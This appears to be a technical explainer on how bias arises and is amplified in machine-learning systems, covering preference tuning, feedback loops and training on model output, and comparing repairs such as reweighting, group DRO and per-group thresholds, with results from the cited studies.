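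Other models show different patterns. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in OLMo 2 7B fell at every stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Developers who find too little variety should therefore check the example answers before blaming the raters.

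### Who the raters are and what they can choose

Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it sees. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People in every country disagreed widely. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English. The models' answers leaned so consistently towards secular values and self-expression that they covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

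When a model wrote four answers to a request, on average only 15% of these sets of four included an answer with traditional values. A rater who thinks a grieving person should hear about faith can't express that view if none of the answers mentions it, so recruiting more religious raters would not solve this. Asking the model to write all four answers together, with diverse values, raised the figure to 60%, and models tuned on such sets learned people's differing preferences better.

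Many raters are now language models. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, reviews evidence that they favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and answers from their own model family. Using an untuned model as the judge may not remove a preference for predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that later training made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how much they preferred predictable writing when judging.

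### When sharpening helps

If 80% of raters choose the right answer to a sum and 20% misread it, a model should not learn to give the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues report a 37% disagreement rate in one of their datasets and say that much of it is probably random error. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would correspond to a split of roughly 75/25. After tuning at a β of 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the majority's choice more than 99.99% of the time, which is desirable if the 25% were mistakes.

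The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish mistakes from minority views. It assigns the same reward gap whether a quarter of people firmly prefer B or everyone prefers A but picks B by accident a quarter of the time. Showing the same raters the same pair again some weeks later would help to separate the two, because firm preferences should repeat more often than accidents.

Some disagreement between raters is noise, and some has sensible causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that raters often have no real preference between greetings or routine factual answers, and recommends letting them answer "unsure". *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of disagreements from two datasets and found many sensible causes, including ambiguous requests, personal taste in formatting, and different views on when a model should refuse. Treating all disagreement as noise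 would discard this information.

The benefit also depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Sharpening can also entrench errors. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered every model's accuracy. Think lost 79% of its variety on that test and 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations about values, where legitimate disagreement is common.

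### Why stereotype scores can stay the same

A large loss of variety seems hard to reconcile with the finding by Yahia and colleagues that OLMo 2's stereotype scores hardly changed after pretraining. The scores may have held steady partly because they don't measure the size of a preference. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60 of 100 pairs, each by 55% to 45%. If tuning raises all the probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them, the margin becomes 88% to 12%, but the score is still 60. Slocum and colleagues point out that evening out the probabilities of whole answers preserves their order, and sharpening them does too.

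This explanation is incomplete, because the order can change when raters prefer the less likely answer, and because Yahia and colleagues measured far smaller changes in the strength of stereotyped preferences than sharpening to the tenth power would cause. Another likely reason is that tuning acts mainly on answers to requests, not on isolated sentences. A flat stereotype score is therefore no evidence that the range of answers users see has stayed the same.

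### Comparing the model with a survey before and after tuning

Developers can check directly whether preference tuning introduced bias by using questions from an opinion survey of the people the model is meant to serve. They put each question to the copy saved just before preference tuning and to the finished model, then compare both sets of answers with the survey results. To keep decoding settings from affecting the comparison, they should read the answer probabilities or generate answers at a temperature of 1 without truncation. They should also shuffle the order of the options. Outsiders can run the same check on open models such as Olmo 3.

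Suppose 60% of survey respondents choose answer A:

| Model gives A before tuning | After tuning | What probably happened | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 97% | Tuning sharpened a majority view | The value of β, and the raters' actual split |
| 95% | 97% | The skew was there before tuning | The example answers and the pretraining text |
| 62% | 15% | Tuning favoured a minority view | Who the raters were, their instructions and the answers they saw |

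In the first row, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 20. At a β of 0.1, the formula produces that rise when slightly over 57% of raters prefer A, since (0.57/0.43)<sup>10</sup> is already roughly 17. If raters split about that way on similar answers in the rating records, the objective can account for the change. If they split evenly, a preference for typical text or a poorly fitted reward is more likely.

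Developers should repeat the comparison for each group in the survey, because a model can match the national figures while giving answers that few members of a minority group would choose. They should test questions with a correct answer separately, since a model should not repeat a misconception at the rate the public believes it.

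## Tracing bias to feedback from the model's own output

A system can become more biased after release even if its developers never change the training method, because its output affects the data that later versions learn from. People it serves badly may leave and stop supplying data. Text it writes may end up in the next training set. A system that learns from the results of its own choices gets no results for the people it didn't choose. These feedback loops can widen a gap between groups that looked harmless before release, or create one where there was none.

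### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a service whose developers retrain it each round on data from its current users. For each group,

next round's users = this round's users × share who stay + newcomers

The share who stay falls as the group's error rises. Suppose a speech recogniser has 9,000 majority users and 1,000 minority users. It gets 10% of the majority's requests wrong and 30% of the minority's, and loses users at the same rates. Each round, 900 majority users and 100 minority users join. After one round the numbers are

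majority: 9,000 × 0.90 + 900 = 9,000

minority: 1,000 × 0.70 + 100 = 800

The minority now makes up 8.2% of users, down from 10%, so it has less weight in the average loss when the developers retrain. Suppose the new version gets 9% of the majority's requests wrong and 35% of the minority's. After the second round there are 9,090 majority users and 620 minority users, which makes the minority's share 6.4%.

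The average error over current users still fell from 12% to 11.1% between the two versions. Retraining caused only part of the minority's decline. If the developers had kept the first version, departures and arrivals would eventually have balanced at 9,000 majority users and 333 minority users, a minority share of 3.6%.

Two groups of equal size and equal error can become unequal in both. Suppose one group's true value is −1 and the other's is 1, the model predicts the mean for everyone, and a share e<sup>−loss</sup> of each group stays, where the loss is the squared error. With L users in each group, the prediction is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose one group then gains d users by chance and the other loses d. The mean moves towards the larger group by d/L, and that group's loss falls to about 1 − 2d/L. More of its members stay, and its surplus in the next round is about 3d/e,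 or 1.10d. The surplus keeps growing by about 10% a round while it is small. If the developers minimise absolute error instead, the prediction jumps to the larger group's value, however small its surplus.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that started out accurate for two equal groups. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Their evidence from people is more limited. They trained autocomplete programs on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 crowdworkers who retyped tweets in that dialect or in Standard American English. The workers said whether they would keep using the program, and the researchers put the answers into the formula above to simulate the rounds. In the simulation, about 70% of minority users stayed under ordinary training, compared with 85% under worst-case training,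 which protects the worst-served group. But nobody left a real service, and the workers typed assigned tweets, which may not have been in their own dialect. The loop also requires that people can leave, and a job applicant can't opt out of an employer's screening tool.

### When models learn from text that models wrote

Decoding at a temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into 69/31. If developers train the next model only on that output and it learns the new split perfectly, its output at the same temperature is 84/16, and the following model's is 96/4. At a temperature of 0.9 the change is much slower, but five rounds still raise the majority's share from 60% to 66.5%.

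A temperature of 1 preserves the split on average, but rare cases can still vanish by chance. If one main character in a thousand has a trait, there is a 37% chance that it will not appear in a set of a thousand stories, and a model trained only on those stories cannot learn it. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues' finding that indiscriminate training on model output makes the rare parts of the original data disappear, which researchers call model collapse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that bias is a larger concern in synthetic data than in a model's ordinary answers, because developers produce synthetic data at scale and train models directly on it.

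Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop becomes stable. In their example, two-thirds of the women in a set of healthcare photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A program that always picks the most likely label will therefore label every woman a nurse. If the collection starts with 200 nurses and 100 doctors, and users add 300 photographs that the program labelled, the recorded share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. If the program instead assigns labels at random in the original proportions, the share stays at 67%.

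Let δ be the most that a newly trained model adds to the bias in its training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias in the model's output never exceeds the bias in the human data by more than

(m + k)/m × δ

To derive the limit, suppose the bias in the training data has settled at D points above the human level. The model's labels are then D + δ points above it, and the new human labels are at the human level. For D to stay constant, the mixture of m human labels and k model labels must also average D, so D = k/(m + k) × (D + δ). This gives D = kδ/m, so the model's output settles at D + δ = (m + k)δ/m, which is the limit.

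If δ is 2 points, the total drift is at most 4 points when people label half of the new examples and 10 points when they label a fifth. When people label none, there is no limit. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data accumulate.

In an experiment on photographs of activities such as cooking, Taori and Hashimoto tracked the activities in which women were somewhat overrepresented. About 70% of the human labels for these activities were female, compared with 90% of the first model's labels. After sixteen rounds of feedback, the model's share rose to 95% when it supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. Most of the increase came from the initial training, before any feedback, so a developer who only prevented the feedback would have left about 20 percentage points of amplification in place. Activities with mostly male labels shifted in the opposite direction.

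With text, the decoding rule strongly affected the results. The researchers retrained GPT-2 for 13 rounds in which the model wrote 80% of the new examples, and they counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the program drew words roughly in proportion to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely passage, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's upper limit for their estimate of δ. The most likely passages also became less toxic, though the model's text was already less toxic than the human text at the start. A feedback loop can therefore increase a model's departure from its data in either direction, including one that developers might welcome.

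### Does fairness fail before quality?

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times, discarding the old synthetic text each time. In the seeded version of the experiment, the model continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens. In the few-shot version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones.

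To measure bias, they asked each version to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model recognised the right profession. The researchers squared the 28 gaps, averaged them and took the square root. They tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a test with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they also trained a model repeatedly on the human biographies alone:

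| Further rounds | Seeded: gap | MMLU | Few-shot: gap | MMLU | Human text only: gap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

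Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before quality does, partly because perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded runs. That improvement is not evidence that quality held up, because they measured perplexity on the text each version had just trained on. Model-written text is easy for a model to predict, so perplexity on it can fall while the model gets worse at predicting what people write.

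MMLU is a fairer measure of quality, and it fell by 10 points in the seeded runs. After four further rounds, the model trained only on human text had lost 7.6 points and the seeded model 8.3, so nearly all of the seeded model's loss seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. Over those rounds, the gap grew by 7 points with seeded text but shrank slightly with human text. Synthetic text therefore widened the gap but did little extra damage to general knowledge, which is a more useful finding than the one about timing.

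The best evidence on timing comes from further runs that started each round from an early copy of the model instead of the latest one. After one round of seeded text, the gap was 17.5 and MMLU had not fallen. However, the study has only one run per setting, and in this series the gap later dropped to 14.2 and rose again to 18.3, so a change of 2 or 3 points in a single round is weak evidence. The overall increase is better supported, because all 20 gaps measured after training on synthetic text, across four settings, were larger than every gap in the human-only runs.

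A smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy holds, and here it did not. The few-shot gap fell back to 13.5 only as the model stopped working, with its MMLU score dropping to the level of guessing and its accuracy on professions falling from 80% to 72%.

The gaps for some occupations also changed much more than the single gap figure did. By the fifth seeded round, the model, choosing between "attorney" and "paralegal", recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 21. It recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, compared with 9 at the start. SoFA, a score for how much the probability of a stereotype depends on the gender named, rose from 0.51 to 1.02. But the share of CrowS-Pairs items on which the model scored the stereotyped sentence higher fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

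This was a severe test on one small model, with no complete human biographies in the later rounds. *Technohybridism* cites a finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. That finding is about quality, but Taori and Hashimoto's formula supports the same advice for bias. Human openings are no substitute for complete human examples, since the gap still grew when about half of the text in the seeded biographies was human-written.

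### When early results decide who gets another chance

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2021), Bai, Fiske and Griffiths argued that people can form false stereotypes just by repeating choices that worked. For example, a manager whose first hire from a group fails may stop hiring from it and so never see the results that would correct the impression.

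Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave 16 language models a hiring game based on this research. Each model advised the mayor of an invented city. In each of 40 rounds, it saw a vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It picked an applicant and learned at once whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the models didn't know this.

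The jobs fell into four classes, such as work that calls for both warmth and competence (doctors) or for neither (janitors, according to common stereotypes). If a model tried each group once in each class, chance alone would make one or two of the 16 hires fail. A model that dropped a group after one failure would treat that bad luck as a fact about the group. Wu and colleagues measured the result with a stratification index:

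index = 2 − average entropy of each group's spread over the four classes

The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly, 1 if each group is split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group is confined to one. Random hiring scored 0.25, because such a small number of hires rarely splits perfectly evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading model from each family scored 1.39 on average, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Within each family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly than older and smaller ones, although newer models tend to do better on BBQ.

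The pairing of groups with jobs varied between runs about as much as it did for people, which suggests the models were not just reacting to the sound of the names. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, it scored 1.79 and its pairings varied much less, so some of its pattern may have come from the names or the order of the applicants. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found a similar tendency in simpler repeated choices, where small accidental leads became fixed preferences.

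The models lost no points by sticking with a familiar group, since all the groups were equally good, and at 90% success they had little reason to experiment. One objection is therefore that they did nothing wrong under the game's rules. Lowering the odds to 10% did make them try more groups. But when the researchers set the odds for each job at GPT-4o's own estimates, which ranged from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o still scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it. The applicants would also be harmed whether or not the employer lost anything. A better reason for caution is that real employers may wait months to learn whether a hire worked out, and many screening tools don't store results.

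Raising the temperature to 1.5 made a significant difference for only one of the four models tested, and asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus of 1/(1 + n) worked best, where n is the number of people from the group already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa hired in a class earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third one-third of a point. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. If groups really differ in success, for instance because of unequal schooling, such a bonus can reduce the number of successful hires.

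### What to log and watch after release

A vendor's overall figures can miss bias in particular jobs. A study by Rishi Bommasani and others, described by Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, examined automated screening position by position. According to Stanford University (2026), the tools ranked people using game-based assessments and made decisions on many job applications that were biased against Black and Asian applicants. eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports that 156 employers shared 42 models, and that an applicant rejected by one employer was more likely to be rejected by another using the same model. No single employer could detect this pattern from its own records, so the vendor has to track each model's results across its customers.

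Human review of AI recommendations is a limited safeguard against bias and a poor source of fresh data. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose among job candidates with the help of AI recommendations. They largely followed biased recommendations, and even when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's. Developers who retrain on such decisions should not count them as human data in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. Logs should record whether reviewers saw the recommendation before deciding, and some reviewers should decide without it.

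| Loop | What to log | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly served users leave | Users, newcomers, departures and errors in each group | Retrain with the groups in their original proportions |
| Models train on model-written text | Who or what produced each example, and the decoding settings | Retrain on the same amount of human text |
| Early results decide later choices | Everyone considered, and how often the system tried each group in each role | Repeat the decisions with the memory of past results emptied |

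Developers also need a fixed test set of human examples from before the model's release. Error rates among current users exclude people who stopped using the system, and perplexity on new training text can improve as more of that text is model-generated. Developers can recognise a model's writing more easily later if they mark it when the model produces it. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers marked machine translations this way to avoid training on them.

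Logs don't record how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer can learn something about this by filling a few interview places at random from everyone who meets the basic requirements. If it interviews 1,000 people a year and reserves 5% of the places, it gets only 50 results a year across all groups, so it will need several years of data or data pooled with other employers.

The team should decide before release how large a change will make it pause the system or stop retraining. Testing ten groups every month at the usual 5% significance level would produce about six false alarms a year, even if the system were fair and stable. Requiring a gap to appear in two separate months' data removes most of these but delays the response to a real problem by a month.

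## Repairing a system that classifies or scores people

Developers who find that a model treats a group worse often start by deleting the field that records group membership. This usually fails because other inputs carry the same information. In the exam answers that Wang and colleagues studied, when two answers had the same mark but only one was by a student still learning English, a simple classifier could identify that one from the wording alone 79% to 83% of the time. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from mortgage lending, where automated systems that supposedly ignore race still approve fewer minority applicants.

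Deleting the demographic attribute along with stand-ins such as an employment gap or a postcode would throw away information that may help to predict the outcome. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* that nobody can audit a model for bias without people's demographic attributes. It is safer to keep these attributes for testing and decide separately whether the model may use them.

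### Grouping by the cause of the gap

Most repairs change how much each group counts in training, so developers have to choose the groups. The groups that show the gap can be the wrong choice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men's and women's X-rays.

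Alloula and colleagues built the same situation into four datasets. Grouping by the trait that showed the gap gave worse overall results than no repair in 10 of 16 experiments. With reweighting methods, this grouping left the worse-off group's error at 30.6%, compared with 29.5% under ordinary training. Grouping by the misleading cue and the correct answer cut that error to 22.1%. The methods still beat ordinary training when more than a tenth of the group labels were wrong, so imperfect labels for the cue and answer groups are more useful than perfect labels for the trait groups.

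### New data or a new target

If a model was trained on too few examples from a group, adding more is the most direct repair and rarely reduces overall accuracy. It won't help if the labels on the new examples carry the old prejudice, in which case the gap between groups stays the same as examples are added. If the records measure the wrong thing, as when a health score predicted cost instead of illness, only training the model to predict something else will help. Either repair can take more work than any other on the list, because it may require months of collecting or measuring.

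Top-scoring answers by English learners were too rare to collect easily, so Wang and colleagues made synthetic ones with a method they call BRIDGE. A language model, GPT-4o, takes the scientific content of a top answer by another student and rewrites it in the style of a real learner's answer. A second program discards results that don't read like a student's writing. The researchers added 20 of these to each training set of about 1,400 answers, which contained only some 5 to 25 real ones of the same kind. For comparison, they also tried adding 20 copies, paraphrases or new real answers. The table gives the amplification of the gap in top scores, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

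| Exam question | No repair | Copies | Paraphrases | New real answers | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

BRIDGE cut the average amplification by 44%, and overall accuracy changed by no more than about 0.2 points on any question. The improvement was statistically significant on questions 1 and 5 but inconclusive on question 3, and the result on question 4 got slightly worse. Copies and paraphrases did little because they added hardly any new wording.

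In these figures, marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low. The program might now recognise good answers by learners, or it might just give learners more top marks, even for weak answers. A school that wanted to use BRIDGE should therefore check for both kinds of mistake separately. The method also assumes that content and style can be separated, which is doubtful in a test of writing.

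### Reweighting and resampling

When the average loss neglects a small group, developers can give its examples more weight. With N examples in G groups, the usual weight for each example in group g is

weight = N ÷ (G × n<sub>g</sub>)

where n<sub>g</sub> is the size of the group. If 1,000 examples split 90/10, a majority example gets 1,000 ÷ (2 × 900) = 0.56 and a minority example gets 1,000 ÷ (2 × 100) = 5, so each group has a total weight of 500. Resampling has the same aim. Developers either draw each minority example nine times as often or keep only 100 majority examples. All of these need a group label for every training example.

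Giving a smaller group's examples more weight stops working when a large model memorises its training data, because a loss of nearly zero is still nearly zero when multiplied by five. Separate loss curves for each group will show this. A smaller model, a stronger regularisation penalty or a shorter training run can make the weights effective again.

Another common scheme has a different purpose. It gives each example the weight

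P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

Suppose 450 of the 900 majority applicants and 20 of the 100 minority applicants are recorded as qualified, which is 47% of all applicants. A qualified minority applicant gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.47 ÷ 0.02 = 2.35, and an unqualified one gets 0.1 × 0.53 ÷ 0.08 = 0.66. In the weighted data, 47% of each group is qualified, but the minority still has only a tenth of the total weight, so it has no more influence than before.

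This can help if prejudice made the minority's recorded rate too low, but it does harm if the minority's rate is accurate and higher than the majority's. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a disease that affects 10% of the majority and 13.5% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population. With the weights, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that change came from the model missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it would not have revealed the harm.

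The minority pays most because of how the weights act. In a simple model that knows each person's group, they shift the log-odds of every prediction, ln[p/(1 − p)], by

log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's rate

The overall rate here is 10.7%, close to the majority's rate, so the minority's predictions fall by 0.26 while the majority's rise by only 0.08.

### Training for the worst-off group

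Fixed weights depend on group size, but a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training to make the largest group loss as small as possible. Each step has two parts:

1. q<sub>g</sub> ← q<sub>g</sub> × e<sup>ηL<sub>g</sub></sup> for every group, then rescale the q's so that they add up to 1
2. θ ← θ − γ × Σ q<sub>g</sub> × (slope of L<sub>g</sub>)

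Here L<sub>g</sub> is the group's average loss, q<sub>g</sub> is its weight, and θ is the model's settings. The step sizes are set by η and γ. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9. With η at 0.1, the second group's weight rises to 0.517 after one step. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 0.67 after ten.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced this procedure. With standard settings it made no difference on the CelebA photographs, where the model got 58.9% of blond men's hair colour wrong under either method, because it had memorised the training data. After the researchers tuned the penalty and the length of training, the errors were:

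| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, worst group | 52.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Hair colour, average | 5.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Contradictions between sentences, worst group | 33.6% | 35.2% | 22.3% |
| Contradictions between sentences, average | 17.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% |

Later work found the advantage to be smaller. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for every method. With this tuning, ordinary training's worst-group error on hair colour was only 20.3%. Across four datasets, the average worst-group error was 19.5% for group DRO, 21.6% for reweighting and 21.2% for discarding examples until the groups were equal. All of group DRO's lead over discarding came from the sentence task. Discarding took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of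 39.

Group DRO needs the same labels as reweighting. It can fail when many of one group's labels are wrong, because that group's loss stays high whatever the model learns, so its weight, q, keeps growing. The developers would see that group's q approach 1 while its loss hardly falls and the other groups' errors rise.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer turns the features extracted by earlier layers into a decision. If a network has learned both the genuine evidence and a misleading cue, the only problem may be that the last layer relies too much on the cue. Developers can then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. This takes little computation, and only the held-out examples need group labels.

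Some studies had found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1:20 to 1:1 in both sets. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training data, so the benefit comes from the balance and not from the retraining itself.

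The method can't make up for features that the earlier layers never learned. If the minority's classification depends on those features, its error stays high even on the balanced examples used for the fit. If the minority is very small, the new layer may instead fit those examples well but do badly on anyone else. With only 40 members available, a balanced set for two groups has just 80 examples.

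### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest repair is to change the score required for a positive decision, without changing the model. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants from one group are qualified, and a cut-off of 0.5 selects 120 of them along with 40 unqualified applicants. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 selects 160 qualified and 96 unqualified applicants. The group's true positive rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the total number of mistakes rises from 120 to 136.

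The system needs data on each person's group when it makes a decision, and this data may be impossible to obtain or illegal to use. For example, US law forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

Adjusting thresholds also can't fix mistakes that a system makes with high confidence. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a program to detect abusive comments. Its error rate was 19.9 points higher on comments that mentioned white people than on comments that mentioned no identity group. Using separate thresholds reduced that gap only to 19.7 points, and increased the gap for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points. Some harmless comments scored as high as real abuse, so no threshold could separate the two.

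Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer had the same weakness. Setting aside the least certain 30% of cases cut the overall error from 5.35% to 0.75%, but at least 14% of the remaining decisions about comments mentioning white people were still wrong.

### How the repairs compare

The best recent comparison is Tan, Hu and Zhang's *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). They tuned every method separately on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They also tuned ordinary training to do well for both groups, which makes it a harder baseline to beat. The table shows how much each repair changed the result for the worse-off group, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Results are measured by AUC for the skin datasets and accuracy for the others. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random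 malignant case above a random benign one.

| Task (groups) | Resampling | Group DRO | Last layer | Adjustment after training | Random image changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair (women, men) | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Gender (white people, others) | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Ethnicity (women, men) | −1.8 | −1.1 | −3.9 | – | +1.4 |
| Visible face (women, men) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
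| Skin cancer (younger, older) | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Skin cancer (lighter, darker skin) | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Type of bird (land, water background) | +0.7 | +0.3 | +4.9 | +5.3 | +0.3 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, neither resampling nor group DRO reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training on photographs of people, and group DRO made both groups worse off on five of the seven test sets. The method in the last column, which randomly alters training images and was not designed to reduce bias, did best overall.

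The results look much weaker than those of 2019 partly because the groups are different. Blond men were a tiny group whose photographs contradicted a misleading cue, whereas these groups are whole sexes, age bands or races. The bird photographs also have a misleading cue, the background, and two of the repairs worked well there. A team that has traced its gap to a misleading cue therefore has good reason to try last-layer retraining. Without that evidence, it is better to start by tuning the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that sets the training steps).

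### When nobody has recorded the groups

A model can be trained to minimise the average loss over, say, the 20% of examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least 20% of the data can have a higher average loss than those examples, however the group is defined. A related method kept more minority users in the autocomplete simulation. But mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses. If 5% of the labels are wrong, those examples could make up a quarter of the worst 20%, and much of the training would go towards fitting errors.

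Just Train Twice uses a first model's mistakes as a rough guide to who is in the minority. Developers train a model briefly, make many copies of the examples it got wrong, and train a second model on the enlarged set. Suppose the first model misclassifies 60 of 900 majority examples and 50 of 100 minority examples. If each mistake counts 20 times, the minority's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 34%. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, this barely improved on ordinary training, with an average worst-group error of 25.9% compared with 26.5%. Balancing training across the possible answers, such as blond and not blond, also needs no group labels and had an error of 23.8%.

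These methods avoid group labels only in training. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation data with group labels. Without those labels, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell by 19.7 points. Adding group labels to a few hundred held-out cases may therefore be more useful than adopting a more sophisticated algorithm.

Programs can also infer the groups. GEORGE, which *AIA²* (2026) uses for comparison, clusters examples that the network represents similarly, then trains the model to improve on the cluster where it performs worst. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that another automatic labelling tool worked poorly when the minority was very small, which is when developers most need it. The study also found that having too few minority cases in the validation data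 made the choice of settings unreliable.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If a model's average error is already as low as possible, most repairs will raise it, but few real models are at that limit. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, random image changes raised overall accuracy on all seven datasets without noticeably hurting the worse-off group on any of them.

Some repairs that help a small group do make the system less accurate overall. In the 2019 hair-colour test, about 85 of every 10,000 photographs showed blond men. Per 10,000 photographs, Group DRO made about 35 fewer mistakes on blond men but about 235 more on everyone else. A wrong hair colour does little harm, but in a medical test the team would have to decide whether fewer mistakes on the small group justified more mistakes on everyone else.

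The objection also depends on the labels being right. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if past lenders turned down qualified Black applicants, a model that approves them won't match the records and will score as less accurate. The lower score is then no reason to reject the repair, but the team needs other evidence, such as repayment data, that the old decisions were wrong.

### Levelling down

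If a system's error rate is 5% for one group and 20% for another, a company can close the gap by raising the lower rate to 20%, without helping anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and argues that common fairness methods do it by default, since the easiest way to equalise a rate is often to raise it for one group and lower it for the other. In tests reported in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, reweighting lowered the privileged group's true positive rate from 70.4% to 64.6% on average, and by 18.9 points in the worst case.

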